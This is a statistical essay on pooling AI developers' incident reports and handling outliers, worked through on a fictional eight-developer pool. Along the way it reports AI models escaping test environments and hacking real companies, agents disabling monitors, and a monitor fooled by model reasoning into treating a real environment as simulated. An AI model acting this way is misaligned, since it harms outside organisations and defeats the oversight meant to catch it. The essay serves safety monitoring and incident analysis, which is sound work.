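A developer's own history may contain more data than the rest of the pool. On two measures, the cut-off is about 9.5 for a new month compared with 24 earlier months, and 31.1 for a new developer compared with six others.

This comparison detects changes in a developer's reports over time, not differences between developers. If H had sent ten overreach reports a month for ten months and then 250 in each of the last two, the jump would be obvious, but if the same 600 reports had arrived at a steady 50 a month, no month would look unusual.

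The calculation assumes that past months are independent and come from a stable process. Frontier developers change their models and monitoring often, so a long history may describe systems that no longer exist. Using only recent months reduces that problem but leaves fewer observations and raises the cut-off.

### Simulating the pool

An analyst can use simulation to set a cut-off for the exact procedure used, including any search for a central subset. The analyst models how ordinary developers differ, generates perhaps 10,000 artificial pools of eight developers from that model, and runs the whole procedure on each pool. The 97.5th percentile of the highest scores from each pool is a cut-off that already allows for eight tests. The same approach can handle several measures, unequal numbers of runs and small counts.

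The result is only as reliable as the model, and data from eight developers provide little evidence about how rare extreme rates are. If the logarithms of the true rates follow a normal distribution centred on 120 reports per million, with a standard deviation of 0.15 (close to the spread among the seven ordinary developers), a rate of 600 would practically never occur. If they instead follow a distribution with much heavier tails (Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale), about 3% of pools would contain a rate at least that high. The seven ordinary rates are broadly compatible with either distribution.

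Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the rates provide very little evidence. If all eight rates are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, each developer has a one in eight chance of being the highest. A test that uses only this fact cannot have a false-alarm rate below 12.5%, however extreme H is, and would need 40 developers to reach 2.5%.

*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) bounds the chance that a new point, described by several measures, lies far from a mean estimated from earlier points. This bound also does not require normal data. With one new developer, six earlier ones and two measures, such a bound cannot fall below two in seven, or 29%, because two of the seven developers could be arbitrarily far from the rest, one on each measure.

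An analyst who simulates should therefore publish the assumed distribution with the cut-off and repeat the calculation with heavier tails. H would probably remain unusual under most reasonable choices. G's status could easily change, so asking G how it classifies its incidents would be better than excluding it.

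## How removing a contributor loses evidence of rare failures

Excluding H would do more harm than excluding G, because all three reports of a disabled monitor came from H. A real pool could easily lose evidence in the same way, since a rare failure is usually discovered at one developer before any other reports it.

### Why rare failures first appear as outliers

Suppose that eight developers have the same exposure and the same true rate of some failure, and that each expects 0.1 events in a given period. If events occur independently, the chance that a developer has none is e^−0.1, or 0.905, and the chance that it has at least one is 0.095. Then

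chance that exactly one developer has an event = 8 × 0.095 × 0.905^7 = 0.378,

chance that at least one developer has an event = 1 − 0.905^8 = 0.551.

When at least one developer reports the failure, exactly one does so in about 69% of cases (0.378/0.551). That developer will look different from all the others even though its agents are no worse.

| Expected events per developer | Chance that anyone reports one | Chance that only one developer does, if anyone does |
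|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 10% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

The problem disappears as data accumulate, but by the time the expected number of events reaches one per developer, it is eight across the pool. If the failure is serious, that is a lot of harm to accept for a tidier data set.

H's case is slightly different because H reported three events. If all eight developers had the same rate and caught the same share of events, three independent events would all occur at the same developer only one time in 64. H's agents may therefore disable monitors more often, H may be better at noticing when they do, or a single fault may have produced all three reports. In the last case, the analyst has only one episode, and the 69% calculation still roughly applies.

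### What seven zeros show

Without H, the pool has no disabled-monitor reports in seven million runs. The usual upper 95% bound for a rate when nobody has reported an event is

−ln(0.05) / exposure = 3.0 / 7 million runs = 0.43 per million.

At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no reports in seven million runs would be below 5%. H's observed rate is three per million, seven times this bound. Three events are too few to fix H's rate precisely, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 0.6 to 8.8 per million, is above the bound. If H stays in, the pooled rate is 0.375 per million and the upper bound is 0.97. Removing H deletes the only observations of the failure, which more than halves the highest rate the analyst would consider plausible.

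The bound of 0.43 per million runs applies to reported events. Suppose that the other seven developers' agents disable monitors as often as H's, three times per million runs, but that these developers notice only 5% of cases. Together they would file an average of 7 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.05 reports, and the probability that they file none would be e^−1.05, or about 35%. At 5% detection, the upper bound on their true rate is 0.43/0.05, or 8.6 per million runs, which is well above H's rate.

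A smaller difference in detection explains the zeros less well. The overreach counts would make sense if H caught 80% of cases and the others 16%. If the same shares applied to disabled monitors and H's reported rate were three per million, the others would be expected to file 4.2 reports and would file none only about 1.5% of the time. This treats H's rate as known, which it isn't. If we instead take the pool's three reports as given, the chance that all of them would come from H is about 7%.

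Developers may also detect very few of the cases in which an agent disables a monitor, because the agent interferes with the equipment that would record what it did. If a developer reports zero cases but has never tested its monitors against this failure, its report is weak evidence that the failure does not occur there.

### From Hugging Face to four developers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*, called this the first real-world example of something experts had long warned about. An analyst counting publicly known cases of this kind on 21 July would have found that OpenAI was the outlier, as the only developer with any.

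Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. It notified those organisations on 27 July, along with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments were involved, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

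Other disclosures followed within seven weeks. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a second case on 4 August, this one in an Irregular environment, and that Meta disclosed one on 5 August. On 18 September, Google confirmed three intrusions, according to *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026).

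| Developer | When the intrusions happened | How the developer learned of them | When they became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | Its own review, prompted by Hugging Face | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular case | Not stated | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked |
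| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | A further search in August | After 31 August |

Only Anthropic is on record as having searched, while Meta and Google heard from Irregular. It would therefore be wrong to say that Hugging Face led all of these companies to search, though there is probably still a connection. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault in the test environment before Anthropic's review, and Irregular says that it notified the developers in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* The timing suggests that Anthropic's notice led to the others, but that is an inference.

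Several of the intrusions happened before the one at Hugging Face. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes another, in May, when OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI looked exceptional in July because it was the first to disclose such a case, but Anthropic had had one six months earlier without knowing it.

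Nobody knows whether the other cases would have come out anyway. Google had decided that its own cases did not merit disclosure because they had caused no harm, so any pool that relied on its judgement would have recorded none from Google. An analyst who had excluded OpenAI in July as atypical would have had no reason to ask the other developers to look for cases of their own.

These disclosures are less independent than they appear. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the breaches at all four developers as one issue. In each, a configuration error left internet access open in a test that should have been sealed. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's models forced their way out. The Irregular cases therefore show that models from four developers will enter real systems when a test is misconfigured in this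 way, but they provide little evidence of how often models break out of a properly sealed test. A pool should record which outside testers each developer uses. Otherwise, analysts may count one vendor's error as separate failures by four developers.

The review also produced a rate, which depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic found three incidents, made up of six runs, among 141,006 runs in which its model could have reached the internet. That is 21 incidents or 43 runs per million. (Lebanon24 reported six incidents at an unnamed laboratory, evidently taking the figure from this review and mistaking runs for incidents.) The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had its model read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million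 is only 0.015 per million, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking tests, and averaging over that much unrelated activity can make almost any failure look negligible.

The few runs that went wrong were informative. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. After studying the transcripts, it changed its mind and identified two faults in the models. They tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

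Anthropic had never tried such a scenario before releasing a model and has since added one to its tests. It also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. These are Anthropic's own findings, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### When the ordinary reading is the wrong one

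H's three reports could be correct even though the other seven developers reported nothing similar. NASA scientists faced a comparable situation in 1984, when they processed satellite readings from the previous October that showed extremely low ozone over Antarctica.

In the popular account, NASA's software discarded the low readings, so the agency missed the ozone hole until British scientists published their discovery in 1985. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, teaching material from the Lawrence Hall of Science, gives this account and asks students what NASA should have learned. RealClimate (2017) also gives it, but calls it "mostly true, but not quite".

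Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story's origin and obtained a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, some of them inevitably faulty. According to McPeters, the software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for total ozone, but did not delete it. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the number of flags suddenly rose and the scientists noticed.

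The scientists then looked for a second source, as any careful analyst would. The only ground data available came from the South Pole, where the station reported about 300 units while the satellite showed fewer than 180. Only the station's value was normal for the place, so they doubted the satellite. But the station's value was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that correct data from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite readings. That December, the team submitted a summary for a scientific meeting. The British paper appeared in May 1985, three months before the meeting.

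The popular version is partly true. Bhartia and McPeters say the software could not reliably process values far outside 200 to 650 units, so it at first rejected a large amount of Antarctic data. Although McPeters contributed to both accounts and NASA had a reputation to protect, a separate 1986 paper on the South Pole record called the station's 1983 values erroneous and uncorrectable. This supports the main point that the flags drew attention to the hole and a reassuring but mistaken comparison delayed the announcement by several months.

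In the fictional pool, the analyst should therefore check the seven zeros as carefully as H's three reports. This also favours flagging outliers over deleting them. NASA's scientists could return to the low values because NASA had kept them.

### How much trimming takes away

Removing extreme values can greatly change a pooled result even when the typical value hardly changes. In *Applying Robust Methods to Operational Risk Modeling*, Chernobai and Rachev (2006) analyzed 233 operational losses of more than $1 million each, which firms suffered between 1980 and 2002 through events such as fraud and disasters. They then removed the largest 5% (12 losses) and repeated the analysis.

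| $ million | All 233 losses | Without the largest 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 6,384 | 365 |
| Mean loss | 103 | 40 |
| Median loss | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Annual total that losses should exceed only one year in 100 | 4,257 | 1,642 |

The last row comes from a model in which loss sizes follow a lognormal distribution. It matters most to regulators, because banks must hold capital against unusually bad years. Depending on the measure Chernobai and Rachev used, the 12 losses accounted for 48% to 76% of the capital required. They also made up nearly two thirds of the money lost in the data set.

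Chernobai and Rachev nevertheless defend trimming for some purposes. An event that happens once in 20 or 50 years may not belong in a routine forecast, and a few huge losses can give a very misleading picture of ordinary ones. They recommend running the analysis with trimming to see the general tendency, and without it for a cautious view. They also compare trimming with a stress test, in which a bank adds invented extreme losses to its data to see how much the result changes. An analyst could test the seven zeros in a similar way. If the other developers had missed one disabled monitor between them, the upper bound would rise from 0.43 to 0.68 per million.

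Extreme records can also be wrong. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, in *Robust estimation of operational risk*, argue for methods that resist outliers, partly because banks usually pool loss data from several sources and a single odd record can destabilise an estimate of very rare losses. Amazon's million retracted reports show that this worry applies to AI too. But in that case the remedy was examining the reports, which also identified the 4,376 that Amazon confirmed.

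Federated learning has a closer equivalent to removing a whole contributor. This method trains one AI model on data that stay with their owners, such as hospitals or phone users. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends a proposed change to a central server, which combines the proposals. Because some participants may be faulty or malicious, researchers have designed rules that ignore outlying proposals. The server might take the median, drop the extremes, or use a rule called Krum, which chooses the proposal closest to its neighbours.

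These rules work well if honest participants have similar data, but their data often differs. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose scans reflect the patients in its region, so the hospital's proposal may legitimately point in a different direction from everyone else's. Krum may then switch between groups of honest participants, or treat an attack placed near the centre as the consensus. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) notes that removing outliers can make the trained model worse.

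An attacker can also exploit the differences among honest participants. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that malicious proposals become harder to distinguish from honest ones as those differences grow. A distance-based rule can therefore both reject an unusual but honest participant and accept a dishonest one that deliberately looks normal, such as a developer that hides most of its incidents.

Limiting outliers instead of rejecting them does not fully solve the problem, and researchers do not appear to have settled on an answer. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that two popular methods of this kind are mathematically equivalent, and that both can fail when participants' data differ greatly and many proposals are outliers. That paper and *ProDiGy* each propose a new rule and report better results than earlier methods.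 *LEAN* (2026) does not address the problem because it assumes that every participant is honest.

Whoever pools incident reports has an advantage over the server in federated learning, which has no access to the participants' data. A regulator can read H's three reports and ask H for the logs, so it does not have to judge the reports by how much they differ from the rest.

### How a dominant contributor hides other signals

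An extreme contributor can also hide a signal in everyone else's data, which is a good argument for leaving it out of some calculations. This problem is well known in drug safety. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug, so analysts check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for other drugs. If it does, that combination of drug and side effect may deserve investigation. But if one drug accounts for a huge number of reports of that side effect, the share among "other drugs" rises and the remaining drugs all look unremarkable.

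In the fictional pool, including H's reports hides G's unusual mix, just as it did in the Mahalanobis test. Overreach makes up 135 of G's 325 reports (41.5%) and 1,290 of the 2,883 reports from the other seven developers, including H (44.7%). G's ratio is 41.5/44.7 = 0.93, so G appears to have slightly less overreach than expected. Without H, the share among the others falls to 690 of 2,070 (33.3%), and G's ratio rises to 1.25, with a 95% interval of about 1.08 to 1.44 if reports are independent.

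Real incident counts could produce much stronger masking. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, while the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests. Adding these counts together would make OpenAI's models account for 99.9% of the total and would hide the finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the institute's 19 actions.

Juhlin and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, measured how much masking matters in practice. They developed a procedure that finds drug and side effect combinations with extreme reporting rates, then runs a second analysis without them alongside the first. They applied it to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, and to a regional database from Shanghai.

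Removing outliers increased the number of statistical signals by 25–50% for some critical conditions, including heart attacks and a severe form of muscle breakdown, and produced signals one to two years earlier. The researchers kept the rate of spurious signals from the second analysis at 1%. Across all conditions, however, the number of signals rose by only 3% in both databases, so masking was a serious problem for only a few side effects.

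The study supports temporary omission much better than permanent omission. In VigiBase, 23% of reports mentioned at least one of the influential outliers, so permanently deleting the outliers would have damaged all of those reports. The first analysis, which included everything, remained available throughout. The extra signals are only leads, since an unusually high share of reports does not prove that a drug causes the side effect.

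Juhlin and colleagues removed specific combinations of drug and side effect, not every report from one country or company. Doing the same for H would mean omitting only its overreach reports, as a cellwise method does.

### When to leave H out

Removing a developer hides evidence of a failure when that evidence is in the developer's reports. The risk is greatest for failures so rare that each developer expects far fewer than one case, and for failures that the other developers would probably not notice. When only one developer has reported a failure, reducing that developer's weight can have much the same effect as removal, and so can confidentiality rules that suppress small counts.

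Removing an extreme developer can reveal a signal when its figures are part of the baseline used to judge the others, such as a mean, a spread or a background share. The remaining developers must also have enough reports to make the new comparison meaningful. They have more than 2,000 for assessing G's mix of incidents but none about disabled monitors, so leaving H out cannot reveal anything about disabled monitors.

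An analyst who omits H's overreach count when judging G can still report H's rate of disabled monitors and its interval. The next step would be to check whether the other seven developers have the same problem, as Anthropic did after Hugging Face.

That search doesn't have to cover all seven million of the other developers' available runs. If their agents disabled monitors at H's rate of three per million runs, a thorough review of one million runs would find at least one case 95% of the time. At 0.62 per million, the low end of H's interval, reviewers would need to search about 4.8 million runs for the same chance. If they found nothing, they would have good evidence that H's agents are different, provided that their method could have caught the failure. They could check the method by planting test cases among the logs. They should also list which logs they searched, since Anthropic's first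 review overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

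## Pooling methods that limit one developer's influence

An analyst who keeps H in the pool still has to decide how much its 600 overreach reports should affect the pooled rate. Several methods reduce an extreme developer's influence without deleting its data. Their results for the fictional pool range from about 118 to 235 reports per million runs, mainly because they make different assumptions about how developers vary.

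### Simple averages

The simplest methods, including the median, use only the eight rates. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest rates (H's 600 and C's 90) and averages the other six. A Winsorised mean keeps all eight developers but replaces H's 600 with D's 140 and C's 90 with A's 100. The table also shows the results if H's count is ten times as high, or if G also reports 600.

| Method | Original data | H reports 6,000 | G also reports 600 |
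|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 178 | 853 | 236 |
| Median | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Trimmed mean | 122.5 | 122.5 | 200 |
| Winsorised mean | 122 | 122 | 238 |

The trimmed and Winsorised means do not depend on how extreme H is, but they fail when two developers are extreme and the analyst has allowed for only one at each end. The median would still be reliable with three extreme developers.

The median is less precise than the mean for normally distributed data. CCQM (2013), guidance from the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, gives the median's efficiency as 64% for large samples of such data, so a median of 100 values is about as precise as a mean of 64. The guidance also advises against using robust statistics for fewer than seven values unless there is evidence that they work. The fictional pool just meets that minimum, but METR's pool of four would not.

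All three methods summarize the middle of the data, so they estimate totals poorly. A trimmed mean of 122.5 implies 980 overreach reports in eight million runs, but the developers filed 1,425. Like z-scores, the methods also ignore exposure unless the analyst adds weights.

### The random-effects model

A random-effects model takes account of both exposure and real differences between developers. It assumes that each developer has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution. Analysts usually apply it to the logarithms of the rates. If developer *i* has *x*ᵢ reports in *m*ᵢ million runs, then

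*y*ᵢ = ln(*x*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), with chance variance *v*ᵢ ≈ 1/*x*ᵢ.

The distribution of the true log rates has mean μ and variance τ², the between-developer variance. The DerSimonian–Laird method, a standard way to estimate them, works as follows for the eight developers:

1. Give each developer the weight *w*ᵢ = 1/*v*ᵢ, which is simply its number of reports, and calculate the weighted mean of the log rates. The result is 5.46, or 235 per million.
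2. Add up the weighted squared distances from that mean, *Q* = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − mean)². If developers differed only by chance, *Q* would be about 7, one less than the number of developers. It is 925.
3. Convert the excess into a variance: τ² = (*Q* − 7) / (Σ*w*ᵢ − Σ*w*ᵢ²/Σ*w*ᵢ) = 918/1,103 = 0.83. (If the result is negative, set τ² to zero.) The standard deviation τ is 0.91.
4. Recalculate the weights as 1/(*v*ᵢ + τ²). They now range only from 1.185 to 1.198, because τ² is far larger than any developer's chance variance.
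5. Calculate the weighted mean again. It is 4.96, or 143 per million.

The first step gives 235, higher than the plain pooled rate of 178. On the log scale, a developer with more reports has a smaller chance variance and therefore gets more weight. H gets 42% of the total weight despite having the same number of runs as every other developer. Stopping there would let a developer gain influence by reporting more incidents. Adding τ² cuts H's share to 13%, about one eighth.

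The final pooled rate of 143 is almost exactly the geometric mean of the eight rates. It is lower than 178 mainly because taking logarithms shrinks the gap between 600 and the other rates. The model gives H no less weight than any other developer. If H had reported 6,000 cases, the pooled rate would rise to about 191, so an ordinary random-effects model is only mildly resistant to outliers.

### What the pooled rate means

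Removing H changes the spread much more than the centre:

| | With H | Without H |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 925 | 17.6 |
| τ (log scale) | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Pooled rate per million | 143 | 117 |
| 95% confidence interval | 76 to 270 | 104 to 132 |
| 95% prediction interval | 13 to 1,530 | 82 to 169 |

A developer one standard deviation above the centre has about 2.5 times the typical rate when τ is 0.91, and 1.14 times when τ is 0.13.

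The pooled rate of 143 estimates the median of a hypothetical population of developers. All seven ordinary developers are below it, and H's rate is more than four times as high. Under the model, the population's average rate is e^(μ + τ²/2), or 217 per million, which is higher than the median because a few developers with very high rates raise an average more than a median.

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the centre. A regulator who wants to know what rate to expect from a ninth developer needs a prediction interval, which also includes the differences between developers. A common formula on the log scale is

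pooled value ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the pooled value and *t* is the 97.5th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are developers (2.45 for eight).

The interval of 13 to 1,530 is too wide to be much use, and its lower end is probably misleading because no developer reported fewer than 90 cases per million. The model assumes a symmetric distribution of log rates, so one developer with a very high rate extends the interval downward as well as upward.

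Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption*, illustrate why the pooled mean alone can mislead. They simulated two sets of medical studies with the same true mean effect but variances of 0.0001 and 2.63. Both pooled estimates were 0.52. In another simulated data set, the models gave a high probability that the mean effect was positive, yet the effect in a new study had about a 45% chance of being negative.

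Eight developers also provide little information about τ. A standard 95% interval for τ in the fictional pool runs from 0.39 to 1.22. A developer one standard deviation above the centre would have 1.5 times the typical rate at the low end of that interval and 3.4 times at the high end.

The prediction interval also depends on the method used to estimate τ. The Mandel–Paule method, which the CCQM guidance also lists, sets τ² so that *Q*, recalculated with the new weights, equals its expected value of 7. It gives a τ of 0.60, compared with 0.91 from the DerSimonian–Laird formula, because that formula gives extra weight to H's large deviation. The pooled rate is still about 144, but the prediction interval narrows to 30–680. An analyst should therefore name the method and report the interval for τ.

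### Heavy tails

Replacing the normal distribution of true log rates with one that allows occasional extreme values can make the model more resistant to outliers. In 2008, Baker and Jackson, and separately Lee and Thompson, proposed using Student's *t* distribution, among others. It is almost normal when its degrees of freedom, ν, are large. A smaller ν gives it heavier tails, so a developer like H is rare but possible, and an extreme value has less influence on the estimated centre.

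Baker and Jackson found that long-tailed distributions greatly reduced the weight of outlying studies. According to a review by Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, Lee and Thompson compared normal and skewed models and found only small differences in the estimated mean and variance, but the skewed models fitted the data better and predicted more skewed results for new studies.

These early versions require numerical integration, because only the true effects follow a *t* distribution while the chance errors remain normal. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution for outlier accommodation*, avoid this by giving the observed effect as a whole a *t* distribution. Each developer's usual weight is then multiplied by

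(ν + 1) / (ν + *z*²),

where *z* is its distance from the centre in units of √(*v*ᵢ + τ²). With three degrees of freedom, a developer at the centre gets a factor of 1.33. H is more than eight units away and gets 0.055, which leaves it with less than 1% of the total weight. The pooled rate is about 120, and it would fall slightly, to 119, if H had reported 6,000 cases.

This model's prediction interval is only about 66 to 218, without allowing for uncertainty in the model's estimates. *Meta-analysis Using Flexible Random-effects Distribution Models* points out that the interval depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In this pool, that assumption determines whether H is inside the interval or far outside it, and eight rates are too few to show which shape is right. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* raises the same difficulty for sophisticated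 random-effects models in general. The analyst chose the three degrees of freedom, and a different choice would give a different interval.

### Mixture models

A *t* distribution reduces an outlier's weight, but the fitted model does not classify developers as ordinary or outlying. *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers* (Gumedze and Jackson, 2011) treats an outlier as a study with an inflated random-effects variance. The method tests each study for this inflation, and the analyst can then choose to reduce an outlier's weight.

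Ken Beath developed this idea into a mixture model with two classes of study. Beath (2016), in *metaplus*, describes software that fits it. Both classes have the same mean, but the outlier class has a larger variance. If π₁ and π₂ are the shares of ordinary and outlying developers, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the probability densities of a developer's log rate in each class, then

probability of being an outlier = π₂*f*₂ / (π₁*f*₁ + π₂*f*₂).

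In the fictional pool, this probability is practically 1 for H, about 7% for C and below 4% for each of the others. The pooled rate is about 118. H's data remain in the analysis but have almost no influence on this rate.

The model assumes that outliers are equally likely to lie on either side of the centre, which is questionable if developers with good monitoring report more. It also estimates four quantities (the mean, two variances and the share of outliers), and in this pool the outlier variance is estimated almost entirely from H. Beath recommends the mixture when outliers are extreme, because the *t* distribution then fits badly. In less extreme cases he prefers the *t* distribution, which has one fewer quantity to estimate and is less likely to give unstable results.

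Robust models may not flag a disputed study as an outlier. Beath analysed trials of intravenous magnesium after heart attacks, where one very large trial, ISIS-4, had contradicted the combined result of earlier trials. The mixture model found no outliers. Its two classes had almost identical variances, and the test for outliers gave a *p*-value of 1. The trials varied so much that ISIS-4 did not stand out, and in the pooled estimate magnesium still roughly halved the odds of death. The model could not show whether ISIS-4 or the smaller trials were right.

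### How the models compare in simulations

Panagiotopoulou and colleagues tested 15 models on simulated medical data with known answers. They used 22 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets in each and 14 or 26 studies per data set. The true effects followed a normal distribution, a skewed one or a mixture of two normal distributions. The between-study variance was 0.12 in the moderate scenarios and 2.63 in the large ones. (The fictional pool's 0.83 is between the two.)

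The models' estimates of the mean were off by similar amounts. All did much worse when the variance was large, and the *t* and common-mean mixture models tended to do worst. The ordinary normal model, fitted by restricted maximum likelihood, was no worse than the complicated ones in most scenarios. The complicated models also failed more often. The researchers excluded 44 of the 330 combinations of model and scenario because at least 5% of the data sets gave no stable answer.

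Extra simulations with only five studies gave similar results, except that the most flexible models, which sort studies into an unknown number of groups, did not converge when the variance was moderate. The researchers recommend starting with the normal model and using the others to check how much the results depend on that choice.

This study provides only limited evidence against robust models, because none of its scenarios included a single extreme study among otherwise similar ones, which is H's situation, and none used data generated from a *t* distribution. It does suggest that robust models bring little benefit when all the developers differ widely from one another.

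### Leaving out one developer at a time

Leave-one-out analysis repeats the pooled calculation with each developer omitted in turn. In the fictional pool, the result depends much more on H than on any other developer. Omitting H lowers the DerSimonian–Laird rate from 143 to 117 and τ from 0.91 to 0.13, while omitting any other developer gives a rate between 144 and 153 and leaves τ above 0.9.

In 2010 Viechtbauer and Cheung adapted a set of influence diagnostics from regression to this purpose. The most useful one here is probably the deleted residual, which compares a developer with a model fitted to the others:

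(*y*ᵢ − pooled value of the others) / √(*v*ᵢ + τ² of the others + SE² of the others).

H's deleted residual is 11.1. If the model includes H, the corresponding residual is only 1.7, because H has inflated τ.

Cook's distance is the squared change in the pooled value when a developer is omitted, divided by the variance of the pooled value with all developers included. For developer H, it is 0.38. *Propolis as a Natural Remedy in Reducing Dental Plaque and Gingival Inflammation*, a dental review, treats a study as influential if its residual is beyond ±2 or its Cook's distance is above 1. H falls below the Cook's distance threshold because H itself increases the variance in the denominator. The covariance ratio does detect H's influence, since omitting H reduces the variance of the pooled value to about 3% of its original size.

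*Incidence of Adverse Drug Reactions Among HIV Patients on Antiretroviral Drugs*, a review of studies from Ethiopia, found one study that stood out on nearly every diagnostic. Removing it would have lowered the estimated heterogeneity and made the pooled incidence look more precise. That gain in precision does not justify removing the study, because dropping any sufficiently extreme result has the same effect. *Diagnostic Yield and Incremental Value of 16S rRNA Gene PCR and Sequencing*, a review of tests for heart-valve infections, used the same diagnostics but did not automatically exclude influential studies from its main analysis.

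Beath warns that leaving out one study at a time works only for a single outlier. If G had also reported 600 cases, H's deleted residual would be 1.4, and the analysis would flag neither developer. An analyst can omit developers in pairs instead, which requires 28 analyses for a pool of eight. A mixture model fitted to the same data would still put both G and H in the outlier class.

### How measurement laboratories treat discordant results

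National measurement laboratories regularly face a version of this problem in key comparisons, where they measure the same quantity, such as the amount of lead in a sample, and combine the results into a reference value. Each laboratory learns how far it was from that value and how uncertain the difference is. When the results scatter more than the laboratories' stated uncertainties can explain, metrologists call the unexplained part dark uncertainty, which is the same τ as in the random-effects model.

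In *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, Possolo, Koepke and colleagues at NIST say that distance from the other results alone does not justify excluding a result, even if a statistical test identifies it as an outlier. They prefer gradually reducing a result's weight to rejecting it. They also say that no result should dominate just because its stated uncertainty is small, as H's 600 reports do in the first step of the DerSimonian–Laird calculation. Every participant that stays in the comparison gets an assessment, including those whose results do not count towards the reference value.

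The *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons, 2026) endorses these principles for thermometry and describes the random-effects model as the most appropriate.

Keeping discordant results usually makes the reference value less certain. Possolo and colleagues reanalysed two comparisons in which the official report had used only five of ten laboratories, selected by measurement method:

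| Comparison | Five laboratories | All ten laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in solder (mg/kg) | 197.2, standard uncertainty about 0.45 | 197.4, standard uncertainty 1.1 |
| Lead in wine (ng/g) | 12.12, standard uncertainty 0.03 | 11.88, standard uncertainty 0.17 |

For solder, they used a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution, and the reference value hardly moved even though one laboratory had reported 179. For wine, where the discordant results were all low, they used a skewed distribution, and the reference value moved. In both cases, the larger uncertainty better describes the disagreement among ten laboratories, provided nobody has a good technical reason to set some of them aside.

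Dark uncertainty (τ) is also hard to measure with only a few laboratories. In a comparison of tin in tomato paste, a test found no significant disagreement among the four laboratories, but the interval for τ calculated from their results still ran from 0 to 8.8 mg/kg. The upper end was eight times the median stated uncertainty.

An older method enlarges the uncertainty by multiplying it by the Birge ratio, √(*Q*/(*k* − 1)), where *k* is the number of laboratories. In the fictional pool, the ratio is 11.5, which widens the 95% interval to between 130 and 427 but leaves the pooled rate at 235, where H has pulled it. According to the CCQM guidance, this method is suitable if the unexplained scatter is roughly proportional to each laboratory's stated uncertainty, or if the scatter is small, with a ratio of up to about 1.5. There is no reason to expect such proportionality among AI developers,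 and the ratio here is far above that limit.

The alternative is to base the reference value on the largest group of results that agree with one another. *The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2007) introduced this method, known as the largest consistent subset. The analyst removes as few results as possible until the rest pass a consistency test, which usually compares *Q* with a chi-square distribution.

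At the 5% level, this rule removes C as well as H from the fictional pool. Without H, *Q* is 17.6 and the limit is 12.6. Removing C as well lowers *Q* to 9.6, below the new limit of 11.1. Removing any other developer instead of C would leave *Q* above the limit. The pooled rate for the remaining six developers is 123, with an interval of 115 to 132.

The rule treats C's rate of 90 as an error because it allows for chance but not for real differences between developers. Possolo and colleagues explicitly reject the rule as a basis for choosing results. *Critical Assessment of Current Practice in the Analysis of Key Comparison Data* (Toman and Elster, 2013) proposes a related method that groups laboratories by comparing them in pairs and may then select the largest group.

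Metrologists also disagree about outright rejection. The 2013 CCQM guidance allows automatic rejection at a confidence level of at least 99%, for no more than 20% of the results. Under that limit, an analyst could remove at most one of eight developers. According to the CCT guide, a task group is revising the CCQM guidance.

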